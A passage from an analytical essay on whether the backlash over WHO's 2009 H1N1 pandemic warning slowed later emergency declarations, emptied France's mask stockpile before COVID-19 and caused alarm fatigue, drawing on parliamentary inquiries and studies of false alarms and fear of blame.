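| Fear of angering governments and harming their economies | Documented | June and July |
| Too few staff and too many other crises | Documented | Throughout, but more for the response than for the declaration |
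| Criticism over H1N1 | Inferred, perhaps from unpublished interviews; Chan denied it | Mainly June and July |

Fear of being accused of exaggeration may well have made officials more reluctant in June, but the other reasons they had already written down are enough on their own to explain the delay.

### COVID-19: eight days and one word

WHO's office in China learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when WHO knew of 584 cases, all but nine of them in China, and 17 deaths. Its members were divided, and according to their published statement, several considered it too early to declare an emergency because the choice was so "restrictive and binary". The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one. The committee met again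 on 30 January and recommended a declaration, which he made the same day. Countries outside China still had fewer than 100 confirmed cases and no deaths.

The split therefore delayed the declaration by eight days at most. According to the statement, members disliked having only two options. The statement does not mention H1N1, so a link to 2009 is an inference. Some members may have thought that a false alarm would be damaging, but they could also have wanted evidence that the virus was spreading from person to person outside China.

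Tedros did not call the outbreak a pandemic until 11 March, when there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. By then the word had no formal effect, because the treaty did not define it and WHO had abandoned the six phases that once activated vaccine contracts. WHO had already given its main legal warning on 30 January, and on 28 February it raised its assessment of the global risk from "high" to "very high". An organisation that remembered being ridiculed for saying "pandemic" might give strong warnings like these while avoiding the word.

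But Tedros did not cite 2009 when he gave his reasons. He said "pandemic" was not a word to use lightly, because misusing it could cause unreasonable fear or make people accept that the fight was over. The first reason closely resembles what WHO's critics had complained about in 2010. The second is specific to COVID-19, since WHO was still urging countries to stop the virus by finding and isolating cases and feared that they would give up.

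*Evaluating the WHO’s framing and crisis management strategy during the early stage* (2020) tests whether WHO was slow by comparing its timing in the two pandemics.

| | H1N1 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| From the first case outside the country of origin to the emergency declaration | 11 days | 17 days |
| From the emergency declaration to the word "pandemic" | 47 days | 41 days |
| Confirmed cases outside the country of origin two days before WHO used the word | 26,563 | 28,673 |

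The study concludes that WHO applied consistent criteria and made its decisions in time. WHO did not wait noticeably longer in 2020, which it would probably have done if the backlash had made it much more timid.

But this comparison is less reassuring than it looks. COVID-19 was much more dangerous than H1N1, with about 18% of early cases severe or fatal, so WHO had reason to act faster. According to the study, WHO could have advised against travel to affected areas, as it had for SARS, but it opposed travel restrictions instead. The 47 days in 2009 are also not a neutral baseline, because several governments had pressed Chan to delay declaring a pandemic.

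By 2020 critics had also attacked WHO for warning too late about Ebola. That criticism was more recent than the H1N1 affair, and Ebola had killed many more people than H1N1 had in Europe. If blame were the main influence on WHO's decisions, it should have declared the next emergencies quickly. It did declare one over Zika in February 2016. But when Ebola broke out again in August 2018, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WHO waited until July 2019 to declare an emergency, after its committee had advised against it three times. It is hard to attribute that delay to the 2009 backlash. Concern about border closures and trade is a simpler explanation, because it applied in both Ebola outbreaks.

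### Timidity or repairs?

WHO also changed how it warns after 2009, and several of the changes answered criticisms that its own reviewers had made.

WHO now names the members of each Emergency Committee while they are serving. In January 2020, for example, anyone could see that the COVID-19 committee had 15 members, nine of them academics. Members must declare their interests, and those with a conflict may not take part in the decision. These changes address the secrecy that damaged WHO in 2010. They might also make members more cautious, because the public knows whom to blame, but that is an inference.

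In 2013 WHO replaced the six pandemic phases with four broader ones (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition). More importantly, each government is now supposed to judge the risk on its own territory and act on that, instead of starting its national plan when WHO announces a new phase. False alarms are less expensive when a warning triggers fewer automatic actions, so WHO should find it easier to warn, but governments can also ignore the warning more easily.

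WHO now assesses the severity of flu separately from its spread. Its 2017 method covers how easily the virus passes between people, how ill it makes them, and how much it strains health services and society. With such a method, WHO could have formally called the 2009 pandemic mild by August, but not in April, when its severity was still unknown.

The newest change raises the bar for the strongest warning. In June 2024 the World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations to create a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing international emergency. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. To qualify, a contagious disease must meet all of these conditions:

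- It is spreading widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid international action that involves all parts of government and society.

The second and third conditions bring back something like the severity test that WHO dropped from its flu guidance in 2009. H1N1 would easily have met the first condition in June 2009, but whether it met the second and third would have been debatable. The words "high risk" allow a director-general to act before hospitals are full, and the ordinary emergency declaration still has no severity requirement, so the new conditions aren't necessarily a sign of timidity. Chan could have declared an ordinary emergency in April 2009 under the new rules, just as she did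 under the old.

Most of these changes are better described as repairs, because they correct faults that reviewers found and leave WHO free to warn early. The review of WHO's conduct in 2009 had also proposed two costlier repairs, a $100 million emergency fund and a reserve of health workers, but governments did not act on either until after the Ebola epidemic. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel thought the world would have been far better prepared for Ebola if governments had carried out that review's recommendations.

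The panel also wanted an alert level below the full emergency. Stocking told CMAJ that the declaration was "very much a yes or no thing", and that waiting for it meant acting too late. The COVID-19 committee made the same complaint five years later. An official who fears being blamed for overreacting would find a lower alert much easier to issue, but the 2024 amendments added only a level above the existing emergency.

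## Did the backlash weaken national preparations and public trust?

In France, most of the anger over H1N1 fell on the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot. Ten years later, the country entered the COVID-19 pandemic with about 100 million usable masks in its national stockpile, down from nearly two billion in 2009. Nurses, care homes and family doctors ran short for weeks. Several former ministers and officials said the memory of H1N1 was partly to blame. Both houses of parliament investigated the shortage in 2020, with powers to question witnesses under oath and demand internal documents.

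### How many masks did France have?

France began stockpiling masks in 2005, during the bird flu scare. It bought surgical masks, which stop patients from spreading droplets, and high-filtration masks (FFP2 in the European standard), which protect the wearer. The target was a billion of each. Planners set the surgical mask target by assuming that up to 30% of the population would fall ill and that each patient would need a box of 50.

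Witnesses and official documents give very different totals, mostly because they count different things.

| Masks | Source of the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 billion | Bachelot | 1 billion surgical and 728 million high-filtration masks, plus 500 million that she says she added |
| 1.7 billion | Senate inquiry | Both types in 2009 |
| 1.4 billion | Xavier Bertrand, Bachelot's successor | Both types when he left office in May 2012 |
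| 754 million | Both inquiries | Surgical masks at the end of 2017, including children's sizes |
| 714 million | A former director-general of health | Apparently the same stock without children's sizes |
| 534 million | Both inquiries | Surgical masks at the end of 2019, including expired and defective ones |
| 97–100 million | Both inquiries | Usable surgical masks at the end of 2019 |

Bachelot gave her figure of 2.2 billion masks under oath, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020), but the warehouses probably never held that many at once. The Senate inquiry by Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020), *Commission d’enquête pour l’évaluation des politiques publiques face aux grandes pandémies*, found that deliveries of 408 million high-filtration masks ordered in July 2009 continued until late 2011. In 2010 and 2011 the state also destroyed about 300 million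 expired ones.

### The high-filtration masks expire

High-filtration masks last only three to five years, so the stock expires unless someone keeps replacing it. The stock fell from 700 million in 2010 to 380 million in 2013 and to about 700,000 in 2016.

The first step, which had little to do with the scandal, came on 27 April 2010, when Didier Houssin, the director-general of health, asked the High Council for Public Health whether France should rebuild its mask stock, and with which masks. The state had handed out 180 million high-filtration masks during the pandemic, and 132 million had come back unused. Health workers found the masks uncomfortable.

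The council replied on 1 July 2011. It advised that counter staff and others who deal with the public wear surgical masks, and that high-filtration masks go to the people most at risk, such as health workers. Officials later cited this opinion to explain why they had stopped buying high-filtration masks. But the council had explicitly recommended that the state stock both types. It also wanted carers to consider a high-filtration mask whenever they entered the room of someone who might have a dangerous respiratory infection. To avoid waste, it suggested passing masks to hospitals before they expired and replacing them a batch at a time.

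In January 2012 Houssin's successor, Jean-Yves Grall, proposed a pause in mask purchases until 2014. France still had about 500 million high-filtration masks, and he pointed out that few people had used them in 2009. He also warned that a pause could hurt the French manufacturers. Bertrand's chief of staff approved the pause in March.

Purchases never resumed. In May 2013 the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, issued a policy on protecting workers from dangerous respiratory diseases. It left employers to decide whether to stock masks for their staff. The health ministry concluded that hospitals and self-employed doctors now had to supply themselves. Two former heads of the secretariat, Francis Delon and Claire Landais, testified that the policy was never meant to cover health workers. A third former head, Louis Gautier, interpreted it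 the same way as the ministry.

Whichever reading was right, the ministry did not make sure anyone acted on the policy. The public hospitals' federation knew of it, but representatives of private hospitals, family doctors, pharmacists and care-home doctors said nobody had told them. Hospitals did not have to report how many masks they held. In February 2020 the ministry learned that hospitals in three regions had less than 15 days' supply.

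### The surgical masks fail a test

The surgical masks lasted much longer. From 2012 to 2017 the stock stayed between 730 and 760 million, and Grall ordered 100 million more during his time in office. But 613 million of the masks dated from the mid-2000s and had no expiry date. A new European standard in 2014 set a limit on bacteria in surgical masks, so officials needed to check whether the old ones still qualified. They did not formally request tests until April 2017, and the results arrived in September 2018.

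The mask samples failed, some on filtration and others on breathability. François Bourdillon, who headed the public health agency Santé publique France, told the new director-general of health, Jérôme Salomon, that France lacked the means to protect itself in a pandemic. He recommended writing off all 613 million masks. That left 99 million, most of which would expire by the end of 2019.

On 30 October 2018 Salomon ordered the agency to destroy the old masks and buy 50 million new ones, plus another 50 million if money was left over from buying vaccines. The firm order was too small even to replace the masks that were about to expire, and the agency took more than eight months to place it.

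Salomon argued in his defence that France no longer needed a huge stock of masks, because it could keep a small reserve and order more in an emergency. The idea was reasonable, but it depended on manufacturers delivering quickly. When officials asked the industry, only one company replied. It could make 8.2 million masks a month after 12 weeks' notice, and France could have only 15% of them. The plan also didn't allow for the possibility that every country might want masks at once.

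An expert group under Jean-Paul Stahl, an infectious-disease specialist, had meanwhile sent the agency a draft that appeared to favour a stock of a billion surgical masks. In February 2019 Salomon asked Bourdillon to have the wording changed to avoid hasty decisions that could put them in difficulty, "including on the budget". Bourdillon first objected that the experts were independent, then gave way. The published version gives a billion only as the "need" in a pandemic and leaves the size of the stock open. Stahl later testified that the group had estimated a need but not recommended a stock, though he personally thought France should keep at least a billion masks.

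About 360 million of the condemned masks escaped destruction, partly because a fire at a nearby chemical plant interrupted incineration in September 2019. Marisol Touraine, health minister from 2012 to 2017, pointed out that tests in April 2020 found the masks still filtered almost as well as when new. Officials approved some for non-medical use.

### How the two inquiries divided the blame

The Sénat's *Santé publique* (2020), a summary of the Senate inquiry, attributes the shortage directly to Salomon's 2018 decision, though it also blames choices made throughout the 2010s. It estimates that rebuilding the stock of surgical masks to a billion in October 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis. Alain Milon, who had presented the audit of the H1N1 vaccine purchases to the Senate in 2011, chaired the inquiry.

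*Rapport d’information sur l’impact, la gestion et les conséquences* (Borowczyk and Ciotti, 2020), from the National Assembly's inquiry, spreads the blame more widely and describes a slow loss of interest in pandemics. France last updated its flu pandemic plan in 2011 and last rehearsed it in 2013, after four exercises between 2005 and 2009. An exercise planned for 2017 took place in December 2019, but its subject was by then smallpox. Éric Ciotti, who wrote the report, attributed the neglect to a false sense of security, a wish to save money after H1N1, and the threat of terrorism, which dominated officials' attention from 2015.

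Ciotti also thought ministers should have kept track of the stock themselves. Agnès Buzyn, health minister from 2017 to February 2020, said she did not learn how small the stock was until 24 January 2020. Salomon had known since October 2018. He told the deputies that he had not passed the news on because the loss of hundreds of millions of masks was very bad news but not an "alert".

### What ministers said about the memory of 2009

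Testifying on 1 July 2020, Bachelot said the mockery and accusations had been so violent that she could understand why some of her successors were afraid. She said they had perhaps concluded that doing too much was riskier than doing too little. At the same hearing, Ciotti recalled that police had questioned Bachelot's chief of staff and other senior officials after a referral from the Court of Auditors, though nothing came of it. A civil servant who remembered that would have had a strong personal reason not to overspend on the next pandemic.

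Bachelot had left the health ministry in 2010, so she was guessing about her successors, but Bertrand took over from her and saw the mood himself. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Xavier Bertrand* (2020), he said people felt after H1N1 that the government had done and spent too much, and that it was time to save. When a member of parliament's finance committee proposed cutting the budget of EPRUS, the agency that ran the stockpile, in October 2011, Bertrand argued against it. He also said the shortage was "a question of money, from start to finish".

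Buzyn spoke of "trauma" and thought the memory of H1N1 explained why nobody had told her about the masks, since many people in the system felt they should not overdo things. Houssin said the fierce criticism of 2010 played a major role in weakening France's preparations. Delon, who stayed at the defence secretariat until 2014, said successive ministers had come to think it politically safer to do too little than too much.

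They were describing a chilling effect rather than alarm fatigue, because officials still believed in the threat. Borowczyk and Ciotti note that the government still warned of a dangerous new pandemic in its 2013 defence white paper and its 2017 strategic review.

These witnesses also had their own reasons to bring up 2009. Houssin and Bachelot had run the response that critics attacked, and COVID-19 gave them a chance to be proved right. It was more comfortable for Buzyn to blame an old trauma than a failure to ask about the stock. Bertrand blamed the policy of 2013, although his own office had approved the pause in purchases the year before. Still, their testimony is hard to dismiss because they came from different governments and agreed about the mood.

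### Was it the backlash?

The documents behind the main decisions give other reasons. Grall's 2012 note cited the large stock and the low use of high-filtration masks in 2009. Officials would sensibly have used what they learned in one pandemic to decide what to buy for the next, even without a scandal. In 2013 the ministry relied on the new policy for employers. In 2018 and 2019 Salomon cited a new way of managing stocks and the budget.

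The timing also makes it less likely that fear of another scandal was the main cause. If it had been, the stock of surgical masks should have collapsed soon after 2010, when the memory was fresh. Instead, the stock remained large until 2018, when most of it failed a test that officials had put off for years. In the letter ordering so few masks, Salomon also asked the agency to buy enough antiviral drugs for 10% of the population, which he is unlikely to have done if he was afraid of being seen to prepare for a flu pandemic.

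France's stock of antidotes, which had nothing to do with flu, also shrank by about a third between 2015 and 2019. That fits general cutbacks to the stockpile better than embarrassment over H1N1. It also counts against the idea that money simply moved from pandemics to terrorism, because the country would need antidotes after a chemical attack.

The effects of budget pressure and the backlash are harder to separate. The whole stockpile fell in value from €992 million at the end of 2010 to €472 million four years later. Bertrand attributed the first cuts mostly to vaccines and vaccination kits that no longer needed replacing. But the accusation of waste also gave anyone who wanted to cut the budget an argument. The state had spent more than €600 million on the H1N1 campaign, so a ministry that saw pandemics as a priority would have found the €27 million.

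The backlash probably made it easier to neglect the stockpile and harder to argue for spending more on it, but the shortage had more immediate causes. Officials misread or stretched the advice they were given, tested the masks years late and relied on suppliers who could not deliver, and they did not tell the minister. Without the scandal, France might have had more masks in 2020, but those mistakes could have emptied the warehouses anyway.

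### French attitudes to vaccines

The public reacted more quickly. In a regular national health survey, fewer than 10% of French adults were unfavourable to vaccination in 2005. In the next round, which ended in July 2010, about 38% were. Attitudes then improved, and by 2016 about three-quarters of adults were favourable again.

Seasonal flu vaccination fell too. About 65% of people aged 65 and over were vaccinated in the winter before the pandemic, compared with about 56% in 2010–11 and just under half in 2014–15. The share was still just a little above half at the end of the decade.

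This looks like alarm fatigue, but England's experience counts against that explanation. Britain ordered even more H1N1 vaccine than France and vaccinated a similarly small share of its people, yet seasonal flu vaccine uptake among over-65s in England was around 73% both before and after the pandemic. If a feared disease turning out mild were enough to make people stop listening, uptake should have fallen in England too.

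France differed in several ways. Bachelot's campaign had bypassed family doctors, and the French had doubts about vaccine safety from before the pandemic, especially after a 1990s scare over whether the hepatitis B vaccine caused multiple sclerosis. In a survey of 67 countries published in 2016, 41% of French respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, the highest share of any country. People who think a vaccine is dangerous may refuse it even if they take the disease seriously.

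### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

One H1N1 vaccine, GSK's Pandemrix, turned out to cause serious harm. In August 2010 the Swedish and Finnish authorities reported that children and teenagers had developed narcolepsy after receiving it. Narcolepsy is a lifelong disorder in which people fall asleep suddenly during the day, and some lose control of their muscles when they laugh or get excited. Finnish researchers found it about 13 times as often in vaccinated 4- to 19-year-olds as in unvaccinated ones, though it was still rare, at roughly nine cases a year per 100,000 vaccinated young people. Studies in other countries, including England and France, also found a higher risk. In July 2011 the European medicines regulator advised against giving Pandemrix to anyone under 20 unless no other suitable flu vaccine was available.

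Pandemrix, the vaccine linked to narcolepsy, made up more than half of the French government's order. A parent who refused vaccines after hearing about narcolepsy was responding to a real injury rather than to exaggeration of the pandemic's danger.

But narcolepsy cannot explain the first fall in French confidence, because the survey that found this fall ended before the Nordic reports of narcolepsy appeared. Rumours about the vaccine's safety spread in 2009 and may have contributed. Narcolepsy is a more plausible cause of the later damage, including the low seasonal flu vaccination rates from the winter of 2010–11 onwards.

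The two grievances also reinforced each other. People accept a small risk from a vaccine if the disease is much worse. When the pandemic turned out to be mild, the same rare injury became much harder to justify. Families could reasonably ask why the government had urged healthy children to take the vaccine.

### The 2009 story in 2020

Wolfgang Wodarg, who had started the Council of Europe's inquiry into "faked pandemics", returned to public attention in early 2020. In interviews and widely shared videos, he argued that coronaviruses circulate every winter and that nobody would have noticed anything unusual without the new test. He and his supporters cited H1N1 as proof that he had recognized a false alarm before.

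Wodarg had been partly right about H1N1, but that was no evidence about a different virus, and by March hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed. Germany recorded more than 30,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year. It is hard to know how many people he persuaded, or how many already distrusted the authorities and were glad to find a doctor who agreed with them.

The story also circulated in France. Caroline Fiat, a deputy who had been training as a care assistant in 2009, told Bachelot at the July hearing that people asked to wear masks still brought up H1N1 and complained of overreaction. Another deputy at the hearing, Boris Vallaud, quoted the Assembly's 2010 inquiry on drug companies' influence over WHO and noted that Didier Raoult, a Marseille microbiologist, was again raising the question of conflicts of interest.

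By then, though, many politicians were using 2009 to make the opposite point. Fiat also told Bachelot that the coronavirus had proved her right. Deputies praised her for having stocked so many masks, and five days later she returned to government as culture minister. Politicians had cited her as an example of waste for ten years, but within months of the start of a severe pandemic, many saw the same purchases as foresight.

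### Preparations that survived

The scandal also led to some improvements. European governments had competed for vaccine in 2009 and signed secret contracts on terms they later regretted. In 2010 they asked the European Commission to find a way for them to buy together, and an EU law of October 2013 allowed joint purchases, with each country free to join or not. A group of countries reserved pandemic flu vaccine this way in 2019. Joint buying addressed the complaint about bad contracts without making Europe less ready.

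Britain also kept preparing for a pandemic after the expensive false alarm of 2009. It published a new flu pandemic strategy in 2011 and tested its plans in a large exercise, Cygnus, in October 2016. The exercise showed that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, Britain still had stockpiles of protective equipment, but the government had not fixed all the problems Cygnus found, and planners had concentrated too heavily on flu.

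The United States also ran short of masks, though it had no French-style scandal. Its national stockpile distributed about 85 million high-filtration masks during the H1N1 pandemic, and most were never replaced. Fear of looking wasteful is an unlikely reason for the failure to restock, because the loudest American complaint in 2009 was that vaccine came too late. Governments find it hard to keep paying for supplies they may never use, even when nobody has accused them of overreacting.

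## Do false alarms make people stop listening, or stop warning?

We can't observe how the 2010s would have gone without the H1N1 scandal, so people will always be able to dispute how much it contributed to the Ebola delay or the French mask shortage. Experimenters, by contrast, can give some people more false alarms than others and compare how each group responds. Weather forecasters have also issued enough false alarms for researchers to compare places that get many with places that get fewer.

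### False alarms in the laboratory

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, studied this question with a road-salting game, which LeClerc (2014) had described in detail in a dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. In the game, 388 University of Washington students each managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Every night they saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice on whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and not salting cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Players who finished with a good balance won a few real dollars.

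The computer came in four versions, with warning thresholds that ranged from very low to fairly high. The versions with higher thresholds raised fewer false alarms but missed more freezing nights.

| Computer advised salting if the chance of freezing was at least | Nights it advised salting | Share that were false alarms | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Players' average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
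| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

LeClerc dropped 34 players who had salted every night or given odd temperature estimates, which left 354. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, so there was a cry-wolf effect, but it was less than half a point on a six-point scale. Players with the most cautious computer made the worst decisions. Players trusted the least cautious computer slightly more than the others, but it had no measurable influence on what they did, perhaps because its advice had been wrong on 11 freezing nights. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, as a weather service might do to protect its credibility, made no significant difference to players' trust, their decisions or whether they followed the advice.

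For all four computers, more than half of the recommendations to salt were wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how much trust people would lose in a usually reliable source after one mistake.

Half of the players who got advice also saw the probability of freezing, which helped more than cutting false alarms. With the 20% computer, seeing the probability reduced the average expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for perfect play. These players also followed the advice more closely. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes a similar result from two experiments, in which people trusted tornado warnings more when the warnings included probabilities.

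Showing people a probability can also make them less likely to act. In LeClerc's earlier salt experiments, players who saw about a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, just high enough to make salting worthwhile in the experiments, salted less often than players who saw only a temperature. A low probability accurately describes an unlikely disaster, but many people seem to treat it as a reason to do nothing.

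### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared the casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with how often warnings in the same area had been false. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. However, casualty records do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

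*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 people in American counties that had a tornado or a tornado warning between 2008 and 2010. The interviewers asked people what they had done, usually within a month of the event. The paper estimates that each extra ten percentage points in a county's false alarm rate reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing by about 39%. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and nearly a third of respondents were over 65, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

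Four years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect. In their four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people had acted on a past warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

The difference may come partly from the method. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent event, while Lim and colleagues relied on memories that could be much older. False alarms were also so common in the south-east that there was little variation to compare. The average respondent lived in a county where almost 90% of warnings had been false, and about 30% lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false.

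Both teams found that people's impressions of how often their local warnings were wrong did not closely track the actual rate. Lim's respondents guessed 39% on average. When Trainor's team asked people to rate how frequent false alarms were, from 1 for "never" to 10 for "all the time", 65% answered 1 or 2. This casts doubt on the cry-wolf explanation, that people notice warnings keep failing and lose faith in them. Perhaps people adjust without being aware of it, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way that makes residents less likely to shelter.

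*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to act on future warnings. Forecasters therefore cannot protect their reputation simply by warning less. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, and forecasters began paying more attention to false alarms. By 2015 the share of warnings that were false alarms had fallen from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of had fallen from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. That looks like a poor trade-off unless most of the missed tornadoes were weak.

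Studies of other hazards show even less sign of fatigue. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes and floods that found no cry-wolf effect, and LeClerc cites field research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane were willing to evacuate again.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to a pandemic. A false tornado warning sends a family to the basement for perhaps half an hour, and Lim's respondents mostly said they felt relieved and grateful afterwards, and no angrier than before. After H1N1, governments had to explain their large stocks of unused vaccine, and parliamentarians wanted to know who had profited. Weather studies therefore probably understate the resentment that follows an expensive false alarm. But people in tornado country hear many false alarms, while the 2009 pandemic was the first in 41 years, so fatigue had less chance to build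 up through repetition.

### Surveys before and after H1N1

Taylor, Stevens and colleagues (2012), in *Crying wolf?*, had better evidence about pandemics because they had surveyed 2,081 people in the Australian state of New South Wales in early 2007, two years before H1N1 appeared. They asked 2,038 people there the same questions between October 2009 and February 2010, after the state's main wave had passed. Except in the first row, the table shows the share who said they would be "very" or "extremely" concerned or willing in a future pandemic.

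| | 2007 | 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought a pandemic very or extremely likely | 14.9% | 42.8% |
| Concerned for themselves or their family | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Willing to be vaccinated | 75.4% | 64.6% |
| Willing to isolate themselves | 70.2% | 67.9% |
| Willing to wear a mask | 59.9% | 56.9% |

People had learned that pandemics happen and had become less afraid of them. Since people who were more concerned were more willing to take every precaution, the fall in concern could well lead to alarm fatigue, meaning a weaker response to the next warning.

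But general fatigue should have reduced willingness to take all three precautions, and only willingness to be vaccinated fell much. The small drop in willingness to isolate was not statistically significant, and the drop for masks became significant only after Taylor and colleagues adjusted for differences between the two samples. Australian media were questioning the new vaccine's safety during the second survey. Some respondents had probably become warier of a rushed vaccine rather than tired of warnings, as may also have happened in France.

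The Council of Europe held its first hearing less than a month before the second survey ended, so the survey can show little about how the accusations affected public opinion. It also cannot show whether the change lasted. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes might have shifted between 2007 and 2010 for reasons unrelated to H1N1.

Stated willingness is also a poor guide to what people will do. Almost two-thirds of respondents in the second survey said they were very or extremely willing to be vaccinated in a future pandemic, but only 18.1% of Australians got the H1N1 vaccine. Those who refused it mostly thought the flu posed little risk to them or worried about side effects.

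### How much trust should one false alarm cost?

Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable, because the warner may really be unreliable. How much loss is reasonable depends on how confident the warning was.

Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be accurate or an alarmist. The warner says there is a 10% chance of disaster, and no disaster follows. When a warner gives that figure, disaster follows 10% of the time if the warner is accurate, but only 1% of the time if the warner is an alarmist.

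An accurate warner would have got this result 90% of the time and an alarmist 99% of the time. The listener started with even odds, so their confidence that the warner is accurate falls only slightly, from 50% to 90 / (90 + 99), or about 48%. After five such false alarms in a row, it falls to about 38%.

If the warner had said 90% instead, a single miss would lower confidence to 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%, because an accurate warner would be wrong only 10% of the time. It would take 24 misses on warnings of a 10% chance to lower confidence that far.

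The listener can use this confidence to work out how seriously to take the next warning of the same strength.

| Warner's record | Confidence that the warner is accurate | Chance of disaster after the next warning |
|---|---|---|
| Says 10%, no record yet | 50% | 5.5% |
| Said 10%, one miss | 48% | 5.3% |
| Said 10%, five misses | 38% | 4.4% |
| Says 90%, no record yet | 50% | 45.5% |
| Said 90%, one miss | 9% | 9.2% |

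Whether the listener should still prepare depends on their action threshold, the lowest probability of danger at which preparing is worthwhile. Someone with a threshold of 1% should keep preparing no matter how many 10% warnings pass without the danger occurring, because even the dangers an alarmist warns about occur 1% of the time. Someone with a threshold of 5% should act on the first three warnings and ignore the fourth, even though neither the danger nor the warning has changed. Alarm fatigue can therefore be rational for people who barely had reason to act in the first place.

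Trust can also come back quickly. If the disaster happens after a 10% warning, confidence rises from 50% to 91%. Even after five such warnings with no disaster, a sixth that was followed by one would raise confidence from 38% to 86%.

The calculation only works if the listener knows how likely the warner thought the disaster was, and in 2009 the public mostly didn't. WHO declared a pandemic without saying how likely a severe one was, and Britain published a worst case of 65,000 deaths without a probability. A listener who took either as a near-certain catastrophe would react to the mild outcome as if a 90% forecast had failed. An official who had always thought the chance of catastrophe was small would barely change their mind. The two could disagree sharply about the same event without either reasoning poorly.

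A miss should also count only once, however many times the warning was repeated. Two hundred frightening press conferences about one virus are still one prediction, and someone who counts each as a miss will lose far too much trust in whoever gave the warnings.

### Fear of blame

In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants to test whether people hold back warnings about unlikely disasters because they expect to look foolish if nothing happens.

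In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. If the virus came and there was no vaccine, millions of people would die, but if it never came, the money would be wasted. Half were told that the public would know who gave the warning, and the other half that they would remain anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who would be named were less willing to warn on average than those who would be anonymous (4.56 versus 5.25) and more concerned about blame (4.12 versus 2.90).

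The next study tested whether 539 Americans would care more about anonymity when their warning was likely to be wrong. Some imagined warning of a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others of a storm with a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but the first warning would nearly always be a false alarm. Participants rated their willingness to give up a quarter of a month's income to keep their names off the warning. The average rating was 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one. A Chinese sample of 381 people was more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity for both storms.

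The team also asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine warning of a threat to their town's revenue in a newspaper article. They could sign the article or publish it anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 5, their answers averaged 3.87 for a 1% chance of losing $100 million and 4.14 for a 99% chance of losing $1 million. A higher score must mean a stronger preference for signing, because Caviola and colleagues report that the policymakers favoured anonymity more for the unlikely loss. Both averages are well above the midpoint, which suggests that most of the policymakers leaned towards signing even when their warning would probably turn out to be wrong.

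In another study, 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences considered warning the public and the government about risks from AI. They worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe risk than of a likely but more moderate one, although the two risks were supposed to be equally important to prepare for. Their worry averaged 3.56 for the unlikely risk and 2.96 for the likely one.

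These differences are consistent but modest. In the virus study, people were still more willing than not to warn under their own names. But they were filling in a questionnaire, with no career at stake, and a real official might be much more or much less frightened. Real officials can also be blamed for keeping quiet, as WHO was after Ebola, and must weigh that against the blame for a false alarm.

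### Blame after the fact

People are right to expect some blame for a false alarm. In a study by Caviola and colleagues, judges and lawyers found a decision to warn less justifiable if the danger had not materialised. This outcome bias is striking because their profession requires them to judge what someone could reasonably have known at the time.

A warner can reduce the blame by giving a probability. In another of the studies, participants judged a person whose warning had not come true to be more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the original warning had said the danger was unlikely but worth preparing for. However, LeClerc's experiments suggest that a low probability can make people less willing to act. An official who says "5%" may keep more credibility for later warnings but persuade fewer people to get vaccinated now.

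People were also more willing to warn if others had already done so, or if there was evidence anyone could check, such as an asteroid visible in the sky. The first person to warn of a speculative danger therefore takes the greatest personal risk. In a simulation by the same team, a few people who were unusually worried or unusually indifferent to criticism could set off a chain of warnings from more cautious colleagues.

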